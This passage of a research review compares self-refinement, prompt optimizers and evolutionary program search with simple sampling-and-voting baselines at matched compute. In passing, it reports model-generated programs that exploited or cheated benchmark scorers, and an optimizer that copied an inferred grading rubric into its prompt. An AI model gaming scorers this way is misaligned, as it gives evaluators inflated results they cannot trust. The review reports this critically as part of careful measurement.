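The method beat an ordinary vote over eight samples on average for all four models tested. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.0% to 44.6%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.4% to 58.0%.

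But the comparison matches the number of samples, not the amount of compute, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge. Each refined sample takes 13 calls, so the method makes 104 calls while the vote makes eight. The paper's compute figures imply that the method used roughly 6 to 34 times as much compute as the vote, depending on the model, if a sampled answer takes about as much compute as one at temperature 0. The paper also reports accuracy gained per unit of extra compute, but that figure is positive whenever the method wins, so it can't show whether extra votes would have improved accuracy more.

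A low starting score may also explain the 1.5B model's large jump. It started at 29.4%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 53.2% on the same benchmark with single attempts in *PAG* (discussed below). The starting model may therefore have been solving some problems without giving its answers in a usable form. When Bilal and colleagues removed critique and kept the rewriting, the score was still 55.6%, so critique wasn't the main cause of the gain.

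Two months later, several of the same researchers ran an equal-compute test. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) counted every arithmetic operation, including those for reading prompts and for work that the method later discarded. Their method asks the model to correct a solution, or to copy it exactly if nothing needs correcting. Revision involves no randomness, so once the model returns an exact copy, asking again would produce the same copy. The method then stops revising that solution and uses the compute for a new sample instead. It chooses its answer by a vote across all the final solutions.

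At the largest budget, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the adaptive method tied with plain voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks, and voting led by up to 7.3 points on the other two. The tie on MATH-500, at 84.6%, is weak evidence that revision is as good as sampling. Voting used about 93 votes per question on that benchmark, compared with 15 for the adaptive method, but its accuracy was hardly higher than at a quarter of the budget, so most of the extra votes added very little.

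The adaptive study's plain vote also suggests that more votes could have produced the August paper's gains for this model. On MATH-500, the vote drew about 97 samples per question, close to the 104 calls used by the August paper's refinement method. It scored 84.6% with the same model, compared with 81.6% for refinement, and it also scored higher on the other four benchmarks. The comparison is only rough, because the prompts and some of the test questions may differ between the papers.

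Bilal and colleagues also found that, across all their MATH-500 runs, the adaptive method's revisions fixed 663 answers and spoiled 357. Across models and benchmarks, the balance between fixed and spoiled answers predicted fairly well how revision would compare with voting (correlation 0.76). Where revisions spoiled more answers than they fixed, voting scored 8.7 points higher on average. On LiveBench reasoning puzzles, voting beat revision with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

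The adaptive method clearly beat voting in two settings with Gemma 4, by 7.0 and 14.5 points. In those settings, only 37–41% of the samples had ended with an answer in the required box, and revision raised this to 98–100%. This helps users, but a clearer instruction or a better parser might have achieved the same with less compute.

More revision could also lower accuracy. In one baseline, the model kept extending and revising four solutions, with some randomness in each revision, until the budget ran out. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.3% at the smallest budget to 59.0% at the largest.

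Revision was faster in this test. On one GPU, the adaptive method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, while voting took 176.5 seconds to reach the same accuracy. But both methods worked on only four solutions at a time. With enough hardware, voting could run all its samples at once and would probably be the faster method.

Not every equal-compute study favours voting. *The Sequential Edge* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, reports that making attempts one after another and taking a weighted vote over the answers beats voting over parallel samples at matched compute. Because this method changes both how the model makes its attempts and how the votes are counted, a fair test of revision alone would give the parallel samples the same weighted vote.

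### Feedback from tests and tools

The case for revising is stronger when the model receives new information. A failed unit test shows that a program is wrong and often shows where. The model doesn't have to guess whether to revise, and stopping when the tests pass keeps it from breaking programs that already work. Using the tests is legitimate as long as users would have them too.

The baseline must have the same tests, however, so that it can write new programs until one passes. If a new program succeeds with probability p and a repair uses c times as much compute, the repair, like any edit, is worthwhile only if its chance of success, r, is above c × p.

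The value of p should be the chance that a new attempt succeeds on a problem the model has just failed, which can be much lower than its average success rate. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an 80% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is 42.5%. But about 83% of failed first attempts are on hard problems, so a second attempt at a failed problem succeeds only about 18% of the time. A repair that uses twice the compute of a new attempt therefore needs a success rate above 36%. Using the average for p would raise that threshold to 85% and make repair look worse than it is.

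Olausson and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), measuring success against the number of tokens generated. They found that the gains from repair were often modest, and sometimes disappeared, once they counted the tokens it used. Repair worked better when a stronger model explained the fault. So even when a model has a failed test to work from, it may not understand the failure well enough for repair to beat a new attempt. These experiments used models from 2023 and earlier, and current models are much better at programming. That should raise r, but it also raises p, so it isn't obvious which option gains more.

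### Training a model to correct itself

Training could improve the judgment that revision depends on. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, used reinforcement learning to train one model to solve problems and check its own solutions. The model answers, judges its answer, and revises only if it judges the answer wrong. Training requires an answer key to reward correct answers and correct judgments, but the trained model decides whether to revise without one.

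The training raised the share of its own wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B recognised on MATH-500 from 14% to 76%. The trained model also accepted 94% of its right answers, so revision could spoil at most 6% of them. The earlier formula requires this kind of balance from an accurate model. Using a trained model to pick the best of several answers also beat majority voting, by about 1 point on MATH-500 with the 1.5B model and 1.5 points on AIME 2024 with the 7B model. Mirzaei mentions a similar result by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), whose trained 7B model also beat majority voting when judging its own answers.

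The gains from revision itself were small. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.2% with the 1.5B model and from 80.3% to 82.3% with the 7B model. Jiang and colleagues found that deciding when to revise was essential. When they trained a version that always revised, it soon learned to repeat its first answer.

Jiang and colleagues' main evidence that self-correction beats plain sampling comes from the 1.5B model on MATH-500. Voting over eight self-corrected samples beat voting over ordinary samples at K = 32, which they describe as a fourfold improvement in efficiency. The actual improvement is unclear. Each self-corrected sample takes two calls, or three if the model revises, so the eight samples take 16 to 24 calls. They define ordinary sampling at a given K as drawing 2K samples, so K = 32 could mean 64 samples, in which case ordinary sampling took 2.7 to 4 times as many calls. If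 K = 32 means 32 samples, it took only 1.3 to 2 times as many. They don't give the number of tokens for either method.

None of these figures includes the compute used for training. Someone who already has a trained model can ignore it, but someone deciding whether to train one can't. As with prompt optimization, whether training is worth the compute depends on how many questions the model answers later.

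The self-correcting model should also be compared with a model trained to answer only once. Jiang and colleagues trained such a version of the 1.5B model, and it reached 61.6% with a single answer, while the self-correcting model reached 65.2% after up to three calls. Voting over several answers from the single-answer model might close that gap. In Mirzaei's test of a model of the same size without this kind of training, increasing compute from one sample to the equivalent of about five added roughly 8 points on MATH-500. A stricter comparison would give both versions the same training compute and the same number of tokens per question.

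General training in reasoning doesn't seem to have the same effect as training for correction. Reinforcement learning had already made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 strong at reasoning, but a round of Self-Refine still lowered their average scores. However, those models date from early 2025, and Wan and colleagues didn't match token budgets. Among the equal-budget studies, Wang and colleagues tested nothing stronger than GPT-4. Mirzaei used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, as did Bilal and colleagues, who also switched off the models' thinking modes. A current frontier model may judge its own work much better than any of these. But it also makes fewer mistakes on questions like these, so it would have to be a much better judge for revision to help.

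## Whether prompt optimizers beat generating prompts and keeping the best

A prompt optimizer has scores on example tasks, whereas a model refining its own answer usually has only its own judgment of that answer. Generate-and-select uses the scores only to choose among finished prompts, while more elaborate optimizers also use them, or the failures behind them, to guide the writing of new prompts. The few studies that compare the two approaches directly suggest that the extra steps help on some tasks and add nothing on others.

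### How four optimizers write and choose prompts

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), from 2022, is already a generate-and-select method:

1. Show a model a few example inputs with their correct outputs, and ask it for an instruction that would produce those outputs.
2. Repeat this to build a pool of candidate prompts.
3. Score the candidates on example tasks.
4. Return the one with the best score.

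APE can also vary the best prompts over more rounds, but Chen notes that its developers saw little improvement after the first few rounds and left this option off by default.

Scoring uses most of the compute, and testing every prompt equally wastes much of it on bad ones. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) suggests dropping the worse half of the pool after each round of tests. With 32 prompts and 1,600 rollouts, equal testing gives each prompt 50 rollouts. Halving the pool uses 320 rollouts in each of five rounds, so the last two prompts get 160 each in the final round alone. This method and a similar one beat simpler ways of using the same budget by 3% to 16% on average.

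OPRO gives a model earlier prompts with their scores and has it try to write a better one. The model isn't given any information about which answers were wrong.

MIPROv2 chooses both the instructions and a set of worked examples for a prompt. As described in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), it first collects examples that the model solves correctly, and has a model write varied instructions from a description of the task and the program. It then tries combinations of instructions and examples, using the scores so far to predict which combination to test next. Earlier scores therefore guide which combinations it tests, but not how the model writes the instructions.

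GEPA uses the most feedback because it bases its revisions on the system's outputs and error messages as well as its scores. If a system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7. With Qwen3 8B, it raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, with an average of 3,936, mostly for validation. The main comparisons also included two other optimizers, TextGrad and Trace, but no method that just generates prompts and keeps the best, so they don't show how much of GEPA's gain came from reading failures and how much came from testing many prompts.

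### Six optimizers against the unoptimized prompt

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six methods about 100 candidate prompts each. The methods were APE, OPRO, two evolutionary methods (EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder), a DSPy-style method that adds worked examples, and the researchers' own method, PROSE. Each method ran three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, using 20 questions to choose a prompt and 100 new ones to test it. In 49% of the 72 runs, the chosen prompt scored below the unoptimized one. The table gives average test scores.

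| Task | Unoptimized | APE | OPRO | EvoPrompt | PromptBreeder | DSPy-style | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 75.9 |

The 49% combines tasks with different results. On HelpSteer2, every method's average beat the unoptimized prompt. If all 18 individual runs there also beat it, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks, or 65%, scored below the unoptimized prompt. The average change on those three tasks was slightly negative, so optimizing usually wasted money.

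HelpSteer2 is different because it requires the model to grade responses against a rubric and reply in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku can do this, but it writes ordinary prose unless the prompt asks for another format. Every method that scored 74 or more found the same structure.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a small test of whether a prompt has room to improve. The user generates 10 to 20 prompts and compares the best with the unoptimized prompt on 20 held-out questions. If the best prompt gains less than 2 points, they advise keeping the unoptimized one. If it gains more, they advise using APE-style generate-and-select, because APE showed no sign of overfitting to the training questions.

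Their own table is evidence against this advice. With about 100 candidates, APE gained only 1.3 points on HelpSteer2, which is below the threshold. A user with 10 to 20 candidates could easily have concluded that the task had no room to improve, although it had more room than any of the others. The test can also err in the other direction, since the best of several noisy scores on 20 questions may be high by luck. And a user whose task passed the test and who then ran APE would have missed another 4.5 to 5.5 points that OPRO, EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder found.

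This is good evidence that iteration can help, because the methods tested about the same number of candidates. When a prompt with part of the right structure scores well, an iterative method can generate more prompts like it, while APE has to produce the whole structure in one draft. But the advantage depended on the model. With Amazon Nova Lite, only PromptBreeder beat the unoptimized prompt on HelpSteer2, by 2.1 points.

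Zhang and colleagues also asked whether systems with several prompts need a more elaborate search. They wrote ten prompts for each of two agents that work in sequence, and tested all 100 pairs on 30 questions. The best prompt for one agent didn't measurably depend on the other's prompt, and the best pair beat the combination of the two individually best prompts by at most 3.3 points. At least in simple systems like these, generate-and-select can treat each prompt separately.

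### Generate-and-select against GEPA

Chen made the most direct comparison with GEPA. In each round, the control picks a few training examples at random, has a model write a prompt from them, and scores the prompt on a small validation set. These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini:

| Task | Unoptimized | GEPA | Generate-and-select | GEPA rollouts | Generate-and-select rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
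| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

Generate-and-select tied with GEPA on average and cost $7.70 per task, compared with GEPA's $11.34. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA led by 0.4 points on average. On HotpotQA, generate-and-select gained 23 points with only 20 generated prompts, so most of GEPA's 29-point gain there didn't require reflection.

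The two methods tied overall because their wins and losses on individual benchmarks cancelled out. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, while generate-and-select did better on IFBench (following precise instructions), PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private information) and HoVer (checking claims against several documents).

On HoVer, generate-and-select first got 620 rollouts and scored 45.7, so Chen ran it again with about as many rollouts as GEPA. Using the first run instead would lower generate-and-select's overall average to 59.6, 1.5 points behind GEPA, and its average budget to about 690 rollouts. It would then have produced 86% of GEPA's gain with about a sixth of the rollouts. But GEPA may not have needed its full budget either. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 8B, it found its best IFBench prompt after 678 of 3,593 rollouts.

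Chen also gave generate-and-select larger budgets on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, so there are three tasks on which the two methods had similar numbers of rollouts:

- On HoVer, generate-and-select won by 5.0 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.3 with Qwen3-8B.
- On HotpotQA, GEPA won by 1.3 and 3.0 points, with 12% more rollouts.
- On LiveBench-Math, GEPA won by about 5 points or more with both models. Giving generate-and-select three times as many rollouts raised its validation score but lowered its test score, so it was choosing prompts that suited the validation questions by chance.

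Most of these results come from single runs, so the smaller differences could easily be luck. Where Chen had several runs, the table shows the one with the best validation score, and the budget may not include the others. GEPA averaged 65.2 with the same model in its developers' test, higher than in Chen's test. But the unoptimized prompts also scored higher there, so GEPA's gain was 12.2 points, compared with 10.9 in Chen's test.

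Generate-and-select also produced much shorter prompts, of 227 to 591 tokens compared with 984 to 2,309 for GEPA, which makes every later query cheaper.

### Training the prompt writer

Chen ran a cleaner experiment on StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Chen compared it with a version that kept that model's weights fixed and changed nothing else, so the difference in scores measures what the training added. The prompt writer and the model under test were both Gemma 1.1 7B, and each version ran three times.

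The trained and fixed prompt writers scored within 0.4 points of each other on two groups of classification tasks. The trained writer led by 1.8 points on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects), 2.3 on a set of text-generation tasks, and 4.4 on a set of tasks in which the prompt writer has to work out an instruction from examples. Running the fixed writer for 100 passes through the data instead of 30 reduced the 4.4-point gap to 0.1. Extra sampling could therefore replace training on those tasks, although the trained writer might also have improved with 70 more passes.

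On the main classification benchmarks, the fixed version cost about a third as much as the trained version but took longer, 4.8 hours compared with 4.0. It was cheaper because it needs less memory and could run on a graphics processor that cost about $0.40 an hour instead of $1.50. The 100-pass run took 14.7 hours and cost $5.90, while the 30 passes with training took 6.7 hours and cost $9.98.

### What reading the failures adds

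GEPA differs from generate-and-select in several ways, so Chen's comparison can't show whether reading failures is what helps. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) ran a GEPA-like search with Qwen3.5-9B on five datasets and varied the information the model received when it revised a prompt. In most versions, the model wrote five revisions per round. The search tested each on three examples and continued with the best one if it was an improvement.

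Average test accuracy rose by 8.0 points when the model saw only failed answers, and by 1.4 points when it saw only the current prompt and a task description. But the second version also skipped the three-example test and continued with the first revision. Restoring that test while still hiding the examples from the model raised the gain to 4.5 points, so selection without any view of the failures accounted for more than half of the full gain.

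The rest of the gain came from LiveBench-Math, where seeing failures raised accuracy by 33.7 points, compared with 12.3 for blind revision with selection. On the other four datasets, seeing failures gained 1.5 points on average and blind revision gained 2.5. Each version ran only once per dataset, and rescoring an unchanged prompt could shift its result by more than a point, so it's unclear which did better on those four. In Chen's results, GEPA's clearest lead over generate-and-select was also on LiveBench-Math.

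Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, also found that much of the gain remained when they gave the optimizer no failed answers. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, raised Gemma-4-31B's average score over seven benchmarks from 65.6 to 71.6. When they replaced its instructions and the failed answers with a plain request for a higher score, the average was still 70.0.

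Their main experiment capped each run at 250 calls. GEPA returned its starting prompt in 86% of 105 runs, often because its first validation pass can take 300 calls. It averaged 59.9 over five models, while OPRO averaged 61.5 and BudgetAPO 63.5. They didn't include a generate-and-select baseline, which could have tested ten prompts on 25 examples each within the same budget.

In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) delay full validation until the search has built a pool of 100 prompts. Their method revises prompts using failures, and a new prompt can become a parent once it improves on a small batch of training examples. The method then chooses 20 prompts from the pool for full validation. Choosing them at random did about as well as using a trained predictor. At least one of these two versions beat GEPA in seven of ten comparisons, although GEPA had 30 full validations. Counting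 a win by either version favours the new method, but the result suggests that the search doesn't need validation scores at every step of writing prompts.

### A research agent tested on new topics

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that GEPA's gains can carry over to new questions. They used GEPA to optimize two prompts in a GPT-5.4 agent that searches a document collection and writes a report with citations. The score, from 0 to 1, depended on whether the answer was correct and the citations supported the report's claims. They then tested the agent on 500 tasks about topics that were not used in the optimization.

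The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. Two more optimization runs gained 0.130 and 0.112. The gain is therefore real, but the experiment compared the optimized agent only with the agent's starting prompts, not with the best of a set of independently generated prompts. In a small check, the optimized agent also used 32% more tokens per query, mostly because it read more material, so part of the gain may come from the extra compute.

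Lumer and colleagues also made a "hand-written" baseline by removing memorized answers from the prompt GEPA had found. It recovered 57% of the gain on 100 of the tasks. This shows that general rules, such as putting one claim with each citation, produced much of the improvement, but not that a person would have thought of those rules without GEPA.

Detailed feedback seemed to matter for this agent. GEPA normally received separate comments on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims. With that feedback, the held-out gain averaged 0.075 over two runs on a smaller test. When GEPA received only an overall score, the agent did 0.021 worse than with its starting prompts. Generate-and-select also uses only an overall score, but it might not fail in the same way because it doesn't require a model to diagnose problems from that score.

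### Results on newer models

A stronger model may need less help from its prompt. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested several optimizers on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and found no reliable gains. On a financial analysis task, GEPA raised the score by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the usual variation between repeated tests on the same day. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GEPA accepted no revisions in 28 rounds. On 60 AIME problems, the model already had a perfect score.

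However, the search budgets were very small. By default, Yang and Li used five examples for the search, eight for validation and 20 for the final test. A larger search couldn't improve on the perfect AIME score, but it might improve the results on the business tasks.

Yang and Li also found a large gain on a stronger model, GPT-6. GEPA raised its score on the same financial task from 0.704 to 0.844. (The paper also gives the final score as 0.891, which doesn't fit its reported gain of 0.14.) Some of the gain came from tailoring the prompt to the grader, since GEPA had inferred parts of the scoring rubric from the feedback and copied them into the prompt. Removing that section lowered the score by 0.035. Yang and Li attribute the remaining 0.105 to better instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations. This was a single result with no generate-and-select control, but it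 shows that a strong model can still gain from a better prompt.

The chess benchmark from Lesort and colleagues is larger, with 559 training puzzles, 559 test puzzles and three runs of each method. One of its six optimizers is a random search, which draws sets of puzzles that the model has already solved, adds each set to the prompt as worked examples, and keeps the set with the best score. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with this search and with GEPA on five of the eight models.

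| Model | Unoptimized | Random search over examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.2 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | Kept the original prompt | 31.5 |

The first four models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. The largest gain was on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, where SIMBA, which combines worked examples with written advice, reached 33.9%, and random search was 0.7 points behind. A simpler method that added worked examples without searching over sets of them reached 32.4%, so most of the gain came from having examples in the prompt. GEPA did best on the other three models, but led random search by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Lesort and colleagues used each optimizer's standard settings, so the budgets differed.

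No optimizer improved GPT-5.6 Luna, and one lowered its score to 23.2%. Muse Spark 1.2 had no significant gain either. These were the only two of the eight models that wrote long answers. With the original prompt, Luna averaged about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, while the other text-generating models wrote about 12 to 15. A model that already works through a position may gain little from advice to check for captures and threats. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini wrote short answers and didn't improve significantly either.

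### Which tasks leave room, and what iteration adds

Yang and Li sort the reasons for a low score into three groups: the model lacks the knowledge, it runs out of tokens, or it misunderstands the required format or instructions. They argue that a better prompt can fix only the third kind of failure. When they limited replies to 150 tokens, all six optimization methods stayed near the lowest possible score. When the model lacked specialist knowledge, GEPA added plausible rules about chemistry and physics to the prompt, but the results didn't improve.

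The tasks with large gains fit this explanation. HelpSteer2 needed a format that Haiku could produce but didn't use. In HotpotQA, the system searches twice, and GEPA's prompt included an instruction to use the second search for missing information instead of repeating the question. The starting prompt only listed the inputs and the output.

Many experiments start from bare prompts, which leave more room for improvement than a real user might have. Liu and colleagues, for example, started with "You are a helpful assistant." In *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), a fixed prompt written for arithmetic problems scored 70.0%, compared with 62.4% for a plain instruction and 34.0% for the prompt GEPA found from 30 examples. This is weak evidence against GEPA, because Singh used a personal reimplementation and only 50 test questions, but it is a reason to include a carefully written prompt among the baselines.

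Iteration adds little when a model can write the missing instruction in one draft. On PUPA, generate-and-select scored 4 points higher than GEPA. One of its prompts stated a general rule for removing private details in 742 characters. GEPA's prompt was about eight times as long and included exceptions learned from particular training examples, which Chen thinks didn't carry over to the test.

Iteration helps more when a first draft rarely contains the right instruction but scores or failures can lead towards it. On HelpSteer2, iteration gained about 5 points with Haiku at the same number of candidates. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math was about as large with similar numbers of rollouts, and on HotpotQA it was 1 to 3 points. A user can therefore start with generate-and-select and read the failures of the best prompt. If many of them share a cause that an instruction could fix, GEPA or OPRO is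 worth trying, with new questions for the final comparison.

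## Whether evolving programs beats sampling them independently

Evolution should improve programs more than prompts, because a program has many parts that a search can improve one at a time, while a prompt may need only one or two more instructions. Several studies from 2026 compare evolution with independent sampling on matched budgets. They find that evolution does far better on some problems and no better on others, and that the results for a given problem can change with the model.

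### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues compared three methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, at $20 per problem. Independent sampling produced up to 2,000 complete programs. Sequential conditioned sampling produced 20 programs per round for ten rounds, with three working programs from the previous round and their scores in each prompt, then restarted from scratch. ShinkaEvolve made 500 to 800 proposals. All three methods used the same bare problem descriptions. The table shows each method's best result, with an arrow showing whether higher or lower is better.

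| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
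| Spreading out 16 points ↓ | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangle ↑ | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve usually beat independent sampling but had no clear advantage over sequential conditioned sampling. All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve won five and lost two against independent sampling, and won three and lost four against sequential conditioned sampling.

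Independent sampling's two wins also came on problems where all three methods did badly. On one, it placed 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve placed 402, but mathematicians knew how to place 592 before AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593. On the other, which involved sums and differences of sets, all three methods scored far below AlphaEvolve.

The Heilbronn result is more informative, because sequential conditioned sampling matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365 while independent sampling reached only 0.0334. Neither baseline uses scores to choose which programs to build on, so the difference between them must come from showing the model earlier programs and their scores, or from chance. At least on this problem, a search could reach the best result in the table without a rule that favours high-scoring programs.

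The weakest part of the comparison is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. *Evolution or Illusion?*, by Oved and colleagues, shows how much scores can vary between runs. On circle packing, OpenEvolve's single runs averaged 2.547, but the best of 40 runs reached 2.623. On the Heilbronn problem, EvoX's best run differed from its average by about 0.0057, more than six times the gap between ShinkaEvolve and sequential conditioned sampling. ShinkaEvolve may vary less than these systems, since three runs from the same minimal starting program gave the same circle packing. Even so, several results in the table could change with another run.

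Gideoni and colleagues estimated how much luck affected the baselines by generating more programs than $20 would buy and repeatedly drawing $20 worth from that larger pool. This doesn't measure how much ShinkaEvolve's results would vary. They did try to give ShinkaEvolve good settings. Its defaults were not competitive with the baselines, so they limited how long the model could think before replying, which made each proposal cheaper, and increased the number of islands from two to five. The baselines looked only slightly worse when the budget was measured in evaluated programs instead of dollars.

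AlphaEvolve's results are harder to interpret because its budget is unknown and probably much larger. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat its published results on the uncertainty inequality, spreading out 16 points, the Heilbronn triangle and circle packing. Those results therefore didn't require an elaborate search, although the baseline used problem formulations that other people had designed. Where AlphaEvolve did better, the reason could be its search, its budget or the knowledge in its prompts.

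### Ten machine-learning competitions

Gideoni and colleagues also compared the baselines with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for Kaggle competitions, in which entrants write programs that make predictions from a dataset. They gave each method 24 hours on each of ten past competitions.

Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE on six of the ten competitions. If the two methods were equally good, sequential conditioned sampling would do at least this well about 38% of the time, so this is a draw. The paper reports that independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on three competitions, but its published scores show only two. One of those two was a competition to predict taxi fares, where every method did worse than the median human entrant.

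| Number of competitions | AIDE | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the median entrant | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Bronze medal or better | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Silver medal or better | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Gold medal | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both baselines were more complicated here than on the mathematical problems. A program written in one attempt almost never ran, because the datasets had details that the competition descriptions left out. Gideoni and colleagues therefore let the model see the errors and repair each program until it worked, so even the "independent" samples used feedback. The experiment shows that a system that repairs its programs may gain little from also tracking their scores and choosing which to develop, but it doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary.

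Independent sampling beat the median entrant half as often as the other two methods did, so building on earlier programs probably helped here too. AIDE is simpler than many evolutionary systems, and Gideoni and colleagues did not know of a more complicated one that did better on these competitions.

### Fifteen comparisons at equal tokens

In an October 2026 study, Oved and colleagues ran evolution many more times, with 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three systems (600 in total). They compared these runs with pools of independent samples. The table shows evolution's score divided by sampling's, so 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher. Each range covers the three systems.

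| Task | Equal proposals, gpt-5-mini | Equal tokens, gpt-5-mini | Equal tokens, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
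| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With gpt-5-mini and equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of task and system and did slightly worse in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage "largely vanishes" once they match tokens and remove programs that exploited flaws in the scorers.

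Matching tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 pairs were within 5% even at equal proposals. Outside the Heilbronn problem, it reduced evolution's average lead from 2.8% to 2.2%. Removing programs that exploited the scorer made a much bigger difference. Had Oved and colleagues left them in, the average ratio at equal tokens would have been about 1.35, mostly because of one program that cheated the transaction-scheduling scorer. Evolution used six times as many tokens per proposal, but this mattered little because extra independent samples were no longer improving results much.

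The remaining leads are small but probably not due to chance. Oved and colleagues estimated a 95% confidence interval for each ratio by resampling the runs and samples. Only one of the 15 intervals, for OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, included a tie.

The comparison also stops early, because the sampling pools ran out while evolution was still improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised sampling's score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on Cloudcast. Oved and colleagues therefore regard evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds. That is reasonable for circle packing, where the last doubling added nothing, but less certain for Cloudcast, where sampling was still improving too.

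On PRISM, all three systems tied with sampling in the comparison, at a score of about 26.25. Longer runs can find better programs, since AdaEvolve's best result from 40 full-length runs was 26.788. Nobody knows whether sampling would have found one that good with the same number of tokens.

### When a small percentage is a large gain

Percentage gains in score can hide how much progress a method has made. In circle packing, 25 circles of radius 0.1 fit in the unit square in a five-by-five grid, and a 26th fits in one of the gaps with a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041. The radii sum to 2.541. The best known packing scores about 2.636, so matching it would improve on this obvious layout by only 3.7%.

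EvoX and AdaEvolve led sampling by about 4% on this task. Since neither found a packing better than 2.636, sampling's best can't have been much above 2.54. In other words, thousands of independent programs did about as well as the grid, while evolution covered most of the distance from the grid to the record. Calling this a lead of "5% or less" is accurate but misleading. A more useful measure is the share of the remaining gap that evolution closes,

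(evolution − sampling) / (best known − sampling).

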